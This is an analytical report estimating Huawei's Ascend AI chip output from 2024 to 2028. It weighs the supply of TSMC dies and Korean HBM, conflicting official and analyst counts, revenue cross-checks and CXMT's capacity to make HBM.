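The supply ended in October 2024, when TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo. TSMC's annual report states that it notified the US and Taiwanese authorities that month that a customer's chip might have gone to a restricted company. Sophgo denied any connection and, according to heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*, gave TSMC what it described as proof. The US government evidently didn't believe Sophgo. In November, the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China any chips at 7 nm or below that could be used for AI, and in January 2025 it added Sophgo to the Entity List.

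TSMC's own liability is unresolved. In April 2025 Reuters reported (via Claims Journal, 2025) that the Commerce Department was investigating the company's work for Sophgo and that the penalty could reach $1 billion or more. The law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, which would be $1 billion for $500 million of wafers. The claim in Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* that TSMC "got fined $1 billion" is almost certainly a mistake. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) calls Applied Materials' February 2026 settlement the second-highest penalty in BIS history. Seagate had agreed to pay $300 million in 2023, so a billion-dollar fine on TSMC would have made Applied Materials' penalty the third-highest. In August 2026 the House committee still described TSMC's penalty as "potential".

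Huawei would find it difficult to repeat the scheme. BIS wrote its January 2025 foundry rule in response to the Sophgo case, but Senator Elizabeth Warren argued in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that the rule had lost its force. The rule relied on a licence requirement in another regulation, which BIS had stopped enforcing in May 2025. The House committee believed that TSMC was following the rule anyway. *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that TSMC has halted some Chinese orders at 16 nm and below since the November 2026 rule took effect.

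Huawei could make 1.45 million 910Cs from 2.9 million TSMC dies, or about 1.16 million after packaging losses of 20%. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to run out of these dies by about June 2026. Epoch AI also assumes that the stock ran out during 2026. The exact date depends on how many SMIC dies Huawei used alongside TSMC's, which no outsider knows.

### The memory stockpile

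Until the end of 2024, a Korean company could legally sell HBM to most Chinese buyers, though not to Huawei. BIS announced its HBM controls on 2 December and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that China had obtained 13 million stacks by then. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million between the announcement and the deadline. Samsung had spare memory because it had failed to win orders from Western accelerator makers. Patel and colleagues write that Samsung's Chinese customers then passed the stacks on to Huawei.

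Samsung told Bloomberg that it follows US export rules and has no business relationship with the companies those rules restrict. SK Hynix said it ended all transactions with Huawei in 2020. Both statements are consistent with the teardowns if the memory reached Huawei through other companies.

Seven million stacks in a month, at eight memory dies per stack, comes to 56 million dies. HBM takes months to manufacture, so Samsung can't have made the stacks in response to the announcement. It must have had most of them in stock or nearly finished, which is possible because officials and the press had signalled the controls long in advance. Epoch AI starts from the same 13 million, so its agreement with SemiAnalysis doesn't independently confirm the figure.

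The number of chips that this memory could equip follows from the capacity of a stack. Each memory die in these stacks holds 2 GB, so a stack of eight holds 16 GB. A 910C has 128 GB and therefore needs eight stacks:

**13 million stacks ÷ 8 stacks per unit ≈ 1.6 million units**

That is a maximum for the 910C, because it assumes that Huawei received every stack and lost none in packaging. Epoch AI instead assumes that Huawei received 80% of the stacks and that 80% of packages work. It also subtracts the memory Huawei had already used by the end of 2025. The table reproduces its calculation.

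| Step | HBM stacks |
|---|---|
| China's stockpile | 13.0 million |
| Huawei's share, at 80% | 10.4 million |
| Used for 300,000 910Bs in late 2024 and 2025, four stacks each | −1.5 million |
| Used for 610,000 910Cs, eight stacks each | −6.1 million |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 million |

The 2.8 million stacks would go into 350,000 packages, of which 280,000 would work.

This remainder depends heavily on how many chips Huawei had already made. Patel and colleagues estimate that it shipped 507,000 units in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Under Epoch AI's other assumptions, those units would have used at least 9.8 million stacks, leaving enough for only about 60,000 more 910Cs. The actual remainder may lie between the two estimates, because some of the 2024 chips probably used memory that Huawei bought before the period covered by the 13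 million figure.

Memory became a tighter limit on 910C production than dies. Huawei's stockpiles held enough dies for 1.45 million 910Cs and enough memory for 1.6 million, but SMIC was adding to the dies while other Chinese chip companies were taking some of the memory. Patel and colleagues calculate that with enough HBM, Huawei could have finished 1,175,000 units in 2025 instead of 805,000. They also note that in trade talks China asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM, but not those on lithography tools or on access to TSMC. That request is consistent with a memory shortage but doesn't prove one.

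### HBM that arrived after the controls

Some Korean HBM apparently kept reaching China in 2025. Customs records don't show how much, so analysts infer the amount from company accounts. Two distributors of Samsung memory publish monthly revenue, and analysts allege that sharp rises in it came from restricted sales. SemiAnalysis alleges that the memory travelled inside chips that didn't work.

Epoch AI estimates each distributor's normal monthly revenue and treats anything above it as sales of diverted HBM. It divides this excess by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte, assigns 80% of the resulting memory to Huawei, and divides Huawei's share by the memory that one chip needs. For 2025, this gives enough memory for about 150,000 910Cs. That number corresponds to about $450 million in excess revenue if Epoch AI also allows for packaging losses of 20%.

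Each step could be far off. A distributor's revenue can jump because memory prices rose or it won a large legal order. Buyers of banned goods usually pay extra, and at $30 per gigabyte the same revenue would equip only 75,000 chips. The estimate could also be too low, because the method counts only these two sellers. Epoch AI calls its estimate "highly speculative" and advises readers to treat it as a scenario.

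The two research groups also disagree about whether the trade continued. Patel and colleagues exposed this route and believe it then closed, because the distributors' revenue returned to normal, though they allow that other routes may exist. Epoch AI assumes further trade in 2026, enough for 80,000 units of the 950DT.

A teardown of the 950DT could test that assumption. Its 96 GB version has room for four stacks, so each must hold 24 GB, which rules out the old 16 GB stacks. Any Korean memory in a 950DT would therefore have to come from outside the known stockpile. But finding Chinese memory in a handful of units wouldn't rule out smuggling, just as tearing down a few 910Cs can't establish SMIC's share. The 910C can use the old stacks. Epoch AI assumes that the HBM smuggled in 2025 went into that year's 910Cs, leaving more of the stockpile for 2026. This raises its estimate for the 910C in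 2026 from 280,000 to 430,000.

### The 950PR's cheaper memory

Huawei also responded to the shortage by designing a chip, the 950PR, that probably needs no HBM. The main evidence is still the unconfirmed photograph, in which Epoch AI judges the memory to be too far from the compute dies to be HBM.

The 950PR's bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s is less conclusive by itself, because the 910B reaches about the same figure with four HBM2E stacks. But its bandwidth and capacity together fit LPDDR much better than HBM. Four HBM2E stacks hold only 64 GB, and the eight needed for the 950PR's 128 GB would deliver 3.2 TB/s, as they do in the 910C. Newer kinds of HBM hold more per stack, but they are also faster. Current LPDDR carries about 8.5 billion bits per second on each data wire, so it needs about 1,500 wires to reach 1.6 TB/s, compared with the 8,192 in eight HBM stacks.

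Huawei's description of the memory as "low-cost HBM" may still be partly true. Epoch AI thinks CXMT could have designed a hybrid memory just for Huawei, since a chip with a single memory supplier doesn't have to follow an industry standard. Either way, the 950PR uses memory that China can make in quantity. Huawei planned to ship 750,000 950PRs in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

The 950PR suits prefill much better than decode, as a rough calculation shows. At 1,000 TFLOPS and 1.6 TB/s, it can perform 625 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. In prefill, a prompt of 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) needs about 2,000 operations for every one-byte number in the model, so the chip spends longer computing than reading from memory, and faster memory would add little speed.

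During decode for a single user, the chip performs only about two operations per byte it reads, so its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. If it has to read all 128 GB for each token, it can generate at most 12 or 13 tokens per second. The 144 GB version of the 950DT could generate about 28. Serving many users together uses the arithmetic units more efficiently, because the chip reads the model once for all of them, but it still has to read each user's stored data separately.

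Shortly before Huawei announced the 950PR, Patel and colleagues dismissed LPDDR as unsuitable for large-scale inference and for training leading models with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. Their objection is sound for decode, which reinforcement learning involves a lot of, but too sweeping for prefill. A data centre full of 950PRs would still need chips with HBM to write the answers, so the 950PR makes a limited supply of HBM go further but can't replace it.

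### How much of the 2024–2025 output was foreign

Nearly all the memory in Ascend chips was foreign. CXMT had shipped little HBM by September 2025. SemiAnalysis estimates that it was devoting only about 5,000 wafer starts per month to HBM at the end of that year. Those wafers would not have become finished accelerators until well into 2026. The Ascend 950PR was not yet on sale. Without Korean HBM, Huawei could have finished very few Ascend units in either year.

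The share of TSMC dies is less certain, but Patel and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate. If all of the 2024 units were 910Bs, the units they count for the two years contain about 2.0 million compute dies. If 20% of dies were lost in packaging, Huawei would have used about 2.5 million, all of which could have come from a stock of 2.9 million TSMC dies.

The date when the TSMC dies were expected to run out gives a minimum for how many Huawei had used by the end of 2025. At its 2025 pace, Huawei would use about 0.9 million dies in the first half of 2026. If the TSMC stock was to run out by June, at most 0.9 million dies were left at the start of the year, so Huawei had already used at least 2.0 million. TSMC would then have made at least 80% of the dies for the two years. If Huawei received only 2 million TSMC dies, the same reasoning gives a share between about 45% and 80%.

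One of SemiAnalysis' own figures doesn't fit this account. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. After packaging losses, that is close to the 1,175,000 units they say Huawei could have finished with unlimited memory, but that total should also include TSMC's dies. The SMIC figure may include the TSMC stock. If it doesn't, Huawei hardly needed TSMC's dies in 2025, which contradicts SemiAnalysis' statement that output would have been "much lower" without them.

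SMIC was also making Ascend dies, though at poor yields, so the House Select Committee on China (2025) overstated the case when it said Huawei's "only path" to meeting Chinese demand was illegal purchases from Taiwan. Huawei may have lacked memory for some of SMIC's dies in 2025. It can store those dies until it finds memory for them, so a 910C finished in 2026 may contain a die that SMIC made a year or more earlier.

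## Counts of Ascend output from 2024 to 2026, and why they disagree

A die can wait a year or more for memory, so Huawei can have far more dies in a given year than chips it finishes that year. Published figures therefore depend on whether a source counts dies or finished chips. They also depend on whether it reports plans, capacity or shipments, and on which Ascend models it includes.

The lowest and best-known figure comes from Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads BIS. He told a House subcommittee on 12 June 2025 that Huawei's Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000", according to a reposted Reuters report, *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. For the same year, Vijay Rakesh of Mizuho Securities estimated 700,000, and Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated 805,000. In September 2025 people familiar with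 Huawei's plans told Bloomberg that the company would make about 300,000 910Cs that year and 600,000 in 2026. Gulf News carried the story as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. After 2025 ended, the market-research firm IDC counted about 812,000 Huawei chips shipped in China that year, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*.

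For 2026, Epoch AI gives a median of 1.5 million units and notes that the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected the same number. Huawei planned for half of that total to be 950PRs, or 750,000 units, according to Reuters' sources in RTHK's *Huawei ascends in chip stakes with giant orders* (2026). DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, forecasts in *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* that all Chinese vendors together will ship 2.123 million high-end accelerators, with Huawei taking more than half. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) uses a middle and a high scenario for each year.

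| Source | Date | Year covered | Figure | What it counts | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times | February 2025 | 2024 | 200,000 | 910Bs made | unnamed sources |
| Financial Times | February 2025 | 2025 | 400,000 | planned units: 300,000 910Bs, 100,000 910Cs | unnamed sources |
| Kessler, BIS | June 2025 | 2025 | 200,000 or fewer | Ascend "production capacity" | US assessment, method unpublished |
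| Mizuho | 2025 | 2025 | 700,000 | Ascend units | bank analyst's estimate |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 2024 | 507,000 | units shipped, mostly 910Bs | the firm's own model |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 2025 | 805,000 | units shipped, 653,000 of them 910Cs | the firm's own model |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 2026 | 250,000–300,000 | 910Cs possible with Chinese HBM alone | the firm's own model |
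| Bloomberg's sources | September 2025 | 2025 | about 300,000 | 910Cs; up to 1 million dies for the whole line | Huawei's plans |
| Bloomberg's sources | September 2025 | 2026 | 600,000 | 910Cs; up to 1.6 million dies for the whole line | Huawei's plans |
| Council on Foreign Relations | December 2025 | 2025 | 400,000 or 800,000 | 910Cs | scenarios |
| Council on Foreign Relations | December 2025 | 2026 | 1 or 2 million | 910Cs and 950s | scenarios |
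| Reuters' sources | March 2026 | 2026 | 750,000 | 950PRs only | Huawei's plan |
| IDC | spring 2026 | 2025 | 812,000 | chips shipped in China | market tracking |
| DIGITIMES | April 2026 | 2026 | over 1.06 million | "high-end" cloud accelerators | forecast |
| Wall Street Journal | 2026 | 2026 | 1.5 million | units Huawei expects to ship | press report |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 2025 | 800,000 | finished units | estimate |
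| Epoch AI | 2026 | 2026 | 1.5 million | finished units | model of memory supply |

### Dies and units in the Bloomberg plan

Bloomberg's sources gave numbers for both dies and finished chips, which makes their figures the easiest to check. They described a plan for 1.6 million dies in 2026. Of these, 1.2 million would go into 600,000 910Cs, which have two dies each, and the other 400,000 into 100,000 chips in a new four-die package, for a total of 700,000 finished chips.

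Those totals include dies that Huawei already had in inventory, and they rely on its internal yield forecasts. Some of that inventory came from TSMC, so the totals don't measure how many dies SMIC would make in either year. Adding the 2025 and 2026 totals could also count some dies twice, because a die in storage at the end of 2025 may appear in both.

At two dies each, 300,000 910Cs would have used 600,000 of the million dies in 2025. Bloomberg's sources didn't say what would happen to the other 400,000. If Huawei put them into single-die 910Bs, it would have finished 700,000 units, the same as Mizuho's estimate. If it stored them because it lacked memory, it would have finished only 300,000. Headlines about the 910C leave out 910Bs, which may therefore account for much of the gap between Bloomberg's figure and the higher ones.

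Bloomberg's sources had good access and were willing to criticize Huawei. They called its yields underwhelming and dismissed reports that China would triple its total chip output in 2026 as unrealistic. But they were describing a plan, which soon changed. The 950PR doesn't appear in the September account of 2026 production, yet by March it made up the largest part of that production. The four-die package is also hard to match with any chip Huawei has released. It may be the 950DT, which has two compute dies, if the sources also counted input/output dies. A photograph of the closely related 950PR appears to show input/output dies beside the compute dies.

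### What Kessler's 200,000 could mean

The meaning of Kessler's figure changed as others repeated it. Representative Bill Huizenga had asked him about an earlier figure of 200,000 from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Zafar recounts in *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* that Huizenga asked whether this was the formal US projection and whether it covered Huawei or all Chinese AI chips. Kessler gave 200,000 as a ceiling for Huawei's Ascend line. The hearing summary by Nimitz Tech (2025), a newsletter on congressional hearings, instead presents it as a level that China's total chip production would reach. The Council on Foreign Relations also treats it as a figure for all of China. None of these accounts explains how the figure was calculated or defines a "chip".

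The 200,000 figure, read literally as all the Ascend units Huawei could finish in 2025, conflicts with every other estimate in the table. The conflict is worse if the figure counts dies, because each 910C uses two, so 200,000 dies are enough for only 100,000 910Cs.

The US figure would match Bloomberg's account if it covered only the chips Huawei offered to customers. Bloomberg reported that Huawei told customers earlier in 2025 that it could sell them 200,000 910Cs by the end of the year, and that it reserved about 100,000 more for its own cloud business and possibly some state-linked projects. US officials may have picked up the number Huawei gave customers. Kessler also said that most or all of the chips would go to companies within China, which suggests he was referring to deliveries. But Huawei's "production capacity" should also include its 910Bs and the chips it keeps for itself.

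Kessler could also have meant chips with dies made in China. If TSMC supplied at least 2.0 million of the roughly 2.5 million dies that Huawei used in 2024 and 2025, SMIC supplied at most 0.5 million, enough for at most 200,000 910Cs after packaging losses of 20%. That matches Kessler's figure, but the calculation depends on SemiAnalysis's estimates of total output and of when the TSMC stock would run out. SemiAnalysis itself thought SMIC was making far more dies than this calculation implies.

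Timing may explain part of the difference. Huawei struggled to get 910Cs out for much of 2025, and Bloomberg's sources said output improved meaningfully over the summer, so a June estimate could have been reasonable when it was made but too low by December. Even so, the 200,000 figure doesn't fit the other evidence if it means Huawei's total output for the year. The two narrower readings fit some of that evidence, but only if Kessler left out a large group of chips without saying so.

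Kessler presumably had access to intelligence that private analysts lack. He was also defending export controls and asking Congress for a larger enforcement budget. A low number makes the controls look effective, though he warned the committee against "a false sense of security".

Six months later, US officials were using a figure at least ten times as high. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that they had concluded Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. That assessment helped justify letting Nvidia sell its H200 to China, since the case for keeping Nvidia out is weaker if Huawei is strong. The House Select Committee on China, which opposed the sale, doubted that China could make the 910C at scale "or even at all" and asked the Commerce Department for the evidence by 15 January 2026.

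The two official figures may describe different limits. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had HBM for every die. At a 40% die yield, that would take about 33,000 wafer starts per month, a little over half of the advanced capacity they forecast for SMIC that year. "A few million" is therefore conceivable as an estimate of the dies SMIC could make, but not as a forecast of finished chips. The officials haven't published their reasoning. In his written testimony to the House in July, *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) discussed penalties and staffing but gave no new figure for Huawei.

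### Three estimates near 800,000

Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output from SemiAnalysis, Epoch AI and IDC are within about 12,000 units of one another. Epoch AI takes several of its inputs from SemiAnalysis, so the agreement between those two is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

IDC's number is more reliable in one respect, because it was published after the year ended, while SemiAnalysis published its estimate in September. But IDC probably counts a wider range of products. It recorded about 4 million accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025, including 2.2 million from Nvidia, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*. Nvidia sold an estimated 1 million units of its main chip for China, the H20, in 2024, and went at least one full quarter of 2025 without selling any. The 2.2 million figure therefore suggests that IDC included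 many less powerful cards. For Huawei, these could include cards with the Ascend 310, a small inference chip that the other estimates leave out.

DIGITIMES's forecast supports the same conclusion. DIGITIMES expects Chinese vendors' shipments of high-end chips to rise 136% to 2.123 million in 2026, which implies about 900,000 in 2025. IDC's 2025 figure for the same vendors is 1.65 million. If Huawei also had about half of the narrower high-end market in 2025, it shipped roughly 450,000 of those chips.

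The counts disagree most about the 910C. SemiAnalysis puts Huawei's 2025 shipments of the chip at 653,000, more than twice the figure from Bloomberg's sources. SemiAnalysis's total of 805,000 Ascend units contains 1.46 million compute dies, while Bloomberg's sources put the whole Ascend line at no more than 1 million dies. Confusing dies with units can't explain the gap, because SemiAnalysis's figures are higher for both. Dies made by TSMC can't explain it either, since SemiAnalysis includes them and Bloomberg's total includes dies in inventory. Unless Huawei greatly exceeded its plan late in the year, one of the two accounts is wrong about the 910C.

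SemiAnalysis called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark", and later teardowns supported its claim that the 910C contained TSMC dies and Korean memory. SemiAnalysis also openly argues for tighter controls, and its numbers for both years support that argument. Its high estimate for 2025 shows how much Huawei gained from foreign parts, and its low forecast for 2026 shows how much Huawei would lose without them.

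The Council on Foreign Relations has added to the confusion by misreporting SemiAnalysis's estimate for 2025 as 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, probably because it mixed up two years. SemiAnalysis's September report gives 805,000 for 2025 and forecasts 250,000 to 300,000 for 2026 if only Chinese HBM is used. The Council therefore describes its own scenario of 800,000 chips as twice the highest public estimate, although SemiAnalysis had published almost the same number three months earlier. The Council's article argues for keeping the controls, but its high scenario is still useful because it tests that argument against a number the author thinks unlikely.

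### The parts of Epoch AI's 1.5 million

Epoch AI bases its 2026 estimate on the kinds of memory Huawei can get. The table below also converts each part into H100-equivalents, counting each 910C as 0.79 and each 950, in either version, as 0.51.

| Chip | Memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | probably not HBM | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| 910C | stockpiled Korean HBM | 430,000 | 339,000 |
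| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| **Total** | | **1.5 million** | **about 880,000** |

The largest part of Epoch AI's count, 750,000 950PRs, comes from press reports of Huawei's plan rather than from modelling. The Wall Street Journal's figure also reflects Huawei's expectations, so its agreement with Epoch AI's is weaker confirmation than it looks. Epoch AI's assumption about the 950PR's memory is now better supported, because Reuters' sources say the chip uses "traditional DDR memory".

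According to the same sources, mass production of the 950PR would begin in April 2026, with full shipments in the second half of the year. On JP Morgan's eight-month cycle, a wafer started in April yields chips in December. Shipping 750,000 units in 2026 would therefore require SMIC to have started most of the wafers before April, in which case "mass production" probably refers to packaging. Otherwise, a large share of the chips will arrive in 2027.

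The 910C part is only as reliable as its estimates of stockpiled and smuggled memory. Demand is unlikely to be the limit, since *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported in August that customers had already bought all the available 910Cs. The 950DT was due only in the fourth quarter, so a delay of a few weeks could move many of its 320,000 units into the next year.

SMIC could probably supply the dies. At the yields used in the production arithmetic, 1.07 million 950s need about 2,700 to 4,500 wafer starts per month. The 910Cs need another 2,900 to 6,100 if Huawei has no dies left in stock, for a total of 5,600 to 10,600. Even if China starts only 20,000 advanced wafers a month, 7,000 to 9,000 would remain for AI chips after phone chips are made, enough for most of this range.

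SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026 is far lower than Epoch AI's, but the two expect Chinese HBM to equip similar numbers of chips. SemiAnalysis expected it to equip 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and Epoch AI expects it to equip 240,000 950DTs. Nearly all of the difference between the two totals comes from chips that use other memory. SemiAnalysis published its forecast ten days before Huawei announced the 950PR, and it assumed that the Korean stockpile would be gone by the end of 2025.

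### Do the revenue figures fit?

Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, Tom's Hardware reports. Both numbers come from unnamed sources in one Financial Times article, as Ben's Bites' *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to hit ~$12B in 2026* shows, and the 2026 figure is based on orders already received. Dividing revenue by each count gives an implied average price.

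| Year | Units | Implied revenue per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 200,000 | $37,500 |
| 2025 | 300,000 | $25,000 |
| 2025 | 700,000 | $10,700 |
| 2025 | 805,000 | $9,300 |
| 2026 | 1.06 million | $11,300 |
| 2026 | 1.5 million | $8,000 |
| 2026 | 3 million | $4,000 |

The best public guide to the 910C's price is the CloudMatrix 384, Huawei's system of 384 910C chips, which the Financial Times reported in April 2025 sold for about $8 million. That is roughly $21,000 per chip, including the servers and the network. A total of 200,000 units in 2025 would imply a price far above even that, which is further evidence that Kessler's figure doesn't cover Huawei's whole output.

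The other 2025 counts are harder to choose between. If Huawei sold 200,000 910Cs at $21,000 each and kept another 100,000 for itself, the sales brought in $4.2 billion. The remaining $3.3 billion of reported revenue would then come from about 310,000 910Bs sold at half the price, for a total of roughly 610,000 units. At the same prices, SemiAnalysis's mix would have brought in $15.3 billion, twice the reported revenue. But if the 910C sold for nearer $10,000 and the 910B's price stayed the same, SemiAnalysis's numbers fit well. The revenue comparison therefore weakly supports a total between Bloomberg's 300,000 and SemiAnalysis's 805,000.

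Better price data are available for 2026. Reuters' sources gave about 50,000 yuan ($7,000) for a 950PR and 70,000 yuan ($10,000) for a version with HBM, presumably the 950DT. Epoch AI assumes $20,000 for the 950DT. At Reuters' prices, the 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would bring in about $8.5 billion, leaving $3.5 billion for 430,000 910Cs, or about $8,100 each. That price is low but possible for an older chip sold without a server.

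Huawei has since raised its prices, by about 20% for the 950PR and a reported 60% for the 950DT. If those increases apply to March prices, the 950s alone would bring in $11.5 billion. With 910Cs at an assumed $10,000, the total would be nearly $16 billion, and $12 billion would correspond to only 1.1 million units in the same proportions. Huawei may earn more than it expected in the spring. It also uses some of the chips itself, and may not be paid for December deliveries until 2027. So revenue doesn't rule out 1.5 million units, but it gives some reason to expect fewer. Sales of 3 million would require an average price well below that of Huawei's cheapest new model.

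### Compared with Nvidia

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, about four times as many as Huawei. The average Nvidia chip is equivalent to 3.9 H100s and the average Ascend to 0.59, so Nvidia's output would be about 23 million H100-equivalents and Huawei's 880,000. Huawei's output would be just under 4% of Nvidia's, or as much as 6% within Epoch AI's uncertainty range.

Huawei's unit output nearly doubles from 2025 to 2026, but if SemiAnalysis is right about the 2025 mix, the chips' combined computing power rises only about 50%, from 576,000 H100-equivalents to 880,000, because production shifts to the smaller 950. Actual performance is probably lower in both years. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C delivers about 60% of an H100's performance, although its rated speed is 79% of the H100's.

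Feith (2026) cited a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee. It puts Huawei's 2026 output at 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, or 1% to 2% of the 6.89 million it expects from US production. Measured by total processing performance, the US figure equals about 23.5 million H100s, close to Epoch AI's number for Nvidia alone, so the institute and Epoch differ mainly on Huawei. The institute's range for Huawei runs from about 270,000 910Cs, roughly what SemiAnalysis thought Chinese HBM could support, to about 1.1 million 950s.

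### A range for each year

| Year | Finished Ascend units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 200,000–500,000 | 80,000–200,000 |
| 2025 | 500,000–800,000 | 300,000–580,000 |
| 2026 | 0.9–1.5 million | 0.5–0.9 million |

The 2024 range has the least evidence behind it. Its two ends come from the Financial Times' sources and SemiAnalysis. Nearly all of that year's units were 910Bs.

The low end for 2025 adds 200,000 910Bs to Bloomberg's estimate of 300,000 910Cs. That is half the number of 910Bs that could have been made from the remaining dies. The high end is SemiAnalysis's estimate. IDC's count of 812,000 doesn't justify a higher figure, because it probably includes smaller chips. The number of 910Cs is less certain than the total, and could be anywhere from 300,000 to 650,000.

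For 2026, 1.5 million is better treated as an upper limit than as a midpoint, because reaching it requires Huawei to meet its 950PR target and launch the 950DT on time, and smugglers to keep supplying memory. The low end assumes Huawei ships two-thirds of the planned 950PRs, makes 280,000 910Cs from the stockpile alone, and finishes 120,000 950DTs before the end of December.

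## Forecast models: how large output could be by 2028 and 2030

Huawei will probably use up its stockpile of Korean high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026. After that, its output of the stronger Ascend chips will depend mainly on how much HBM Chinese factories can make. Epoch AI has published a detailed model of that supply. The model's baseline estimates what Huawei could make from Chinese HBM alone, leaving out the stockpile, smuggled HBM and chips that use no HBM.

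### From memory wafers to computing power

An HBM stack consists of DRAM dies, the same basic kind of memory that computers and phones use. CXMT therefore has to choose how many of its DRAM wafers to give to HBM. The model turns those wafers into computing power:

**H100-equivalents = HBM wafers × Huawei's share × usable GB per wafer ÷ GB per chip × H100-equivalents per chip**

The wafer figures come from another SemiAnalysis report, *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, by Wang, Xie and Patel (2026). They estimate that CXMT used about 5,000 wafer starts per month for HBM at the end of 2025, and expect 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI adds a tenth as much from XMC, a smaller Chinese memory maker, and assumes that Huawei gets all of XMC's HBM. In the model, Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% in 2026 to 65%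 in 2028, because Cambricon, Alibaba and others need memory for their own chips.

Accelerators are finished five months after CXMT starts their memory wafers, so chips finished in 2028 use wafers started between August 2027 and July 2028. CXMT's HBM capacity averages about 60,000 wafers per month over that period, well below the 100,000 forecast for the end of 2028. For 2026, accounting for the lag and treating capacity forecasts as year-end figures together cut the estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

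The table shows each step of the calculation for two years. The wafer totals are based on the assumption that capacity grows linearly between year-ends, and the memory per wafer is calculated from Epoch AI's results.

| Step | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| CXMT wafers started in time for the year's chips | about 110,000 | about 730,000 |
| Huawei's part, including XMC's wafers | about 90,000 | about 540,000 |
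| Usable memory per wafer | about 260 GB | about 520 GB |
| Memory in Huawei's finished chips | 23 million GB | about 280 million GB |
| Chips | 240,000 950DTs with 96 GB | about 980,000 960s with 288 GB |
| H100-equivalents | about 120,000 | just under 1 million |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028, so Huawei's output would be about 1% of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty ranges, Nvidia's output would be more than 20 times Huawei's. Huawei's share would be higher in memory bandwidth, at 3.2% of Nvidia's total.

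Huawei's memory supply grows about twelvefold in these two years, while the number of wafers grows only sixfold. Each wafer therefore has to provide about twice as much usable memory, through better yield, denser dies or both.

### Can CXMT keep to this schedule?

Wang and colleagues put CXMT's overall yield on eight-die HBM3 stacks at about 25%, assuming that 35% of the dies pass testing on the wafer and 70% of the output survives stacking. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) gives 20% to 30% for HBM3E, the next and faster generation, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. Doubling CXMT's yield by 2028 is plausible, since the result would still be well below SK Hynix's yield.

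Taller HBM stacks will be harder to make. If 70% of eight-die stacks survive, each die joins successfully about 96% of the time, and at that rate only 59% of twelve-die stacks would survive. Huawei will probably need twelve-die stacks for the 960DT. If that chip has eight stacks, twice as many as the 950DT, each must hold 36 GB and deliver 1.2 TB/s. That is HBM3E speed, but one of Reuters' sources said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 in tests.

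The schedule already looks late. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*, drawing on Korean reporting, described CXMT's HBM3 as still in testing and unlikely to reach mass production in 2026. However, Newsquawk's *China's CXMT plans to mass-produce 12-high HBM next year*, citing the Korean newspaper ETNews in May 2026, reported that CXMT was converting about 20% of its DRAM output to HBM and would mass-produce eight-die HBM3 in 2026. A fifth of CXMT's expected year-end capacity would be 70,000 wspm, more than twice SemiAnalysis's figure.

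CXMT may be skipping HBM3, as Wang and colleagues thought increasingly likely. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that the company had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. In late October, Reuters' sources expected "limited production" within two months. A month later, Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026) reported that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

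At 30,000 wspm, CXMT could supply enough memory for about 80,000 950DTs a month, which would count as volume production. So it has probably missed that target, or will install the capacity but produce little usable memory. But Huawei sells the 950DT with HBM of its own design and, as Downing notes, hasn't named the source. CXMT, XMC or an unidentified plant may be making more than outsiders can see.

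CXMT also has a financial reason to expand HBM production slowly. Wang and colleagues calculate that ordinary DRAM yields more than three times as many bits per wafer as HBM, at a higher margin. CXMT's operating margin was about 70% in the first quarter of 2026, almost entirely from ordinary DRAM. If it gave a fifth of its wafers to HBM in 2028, those wafers would yield less than a tenth of its total memory output. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, CXMT sets out plans to spend 29.5 billion yuan and doesn't mention HBM.

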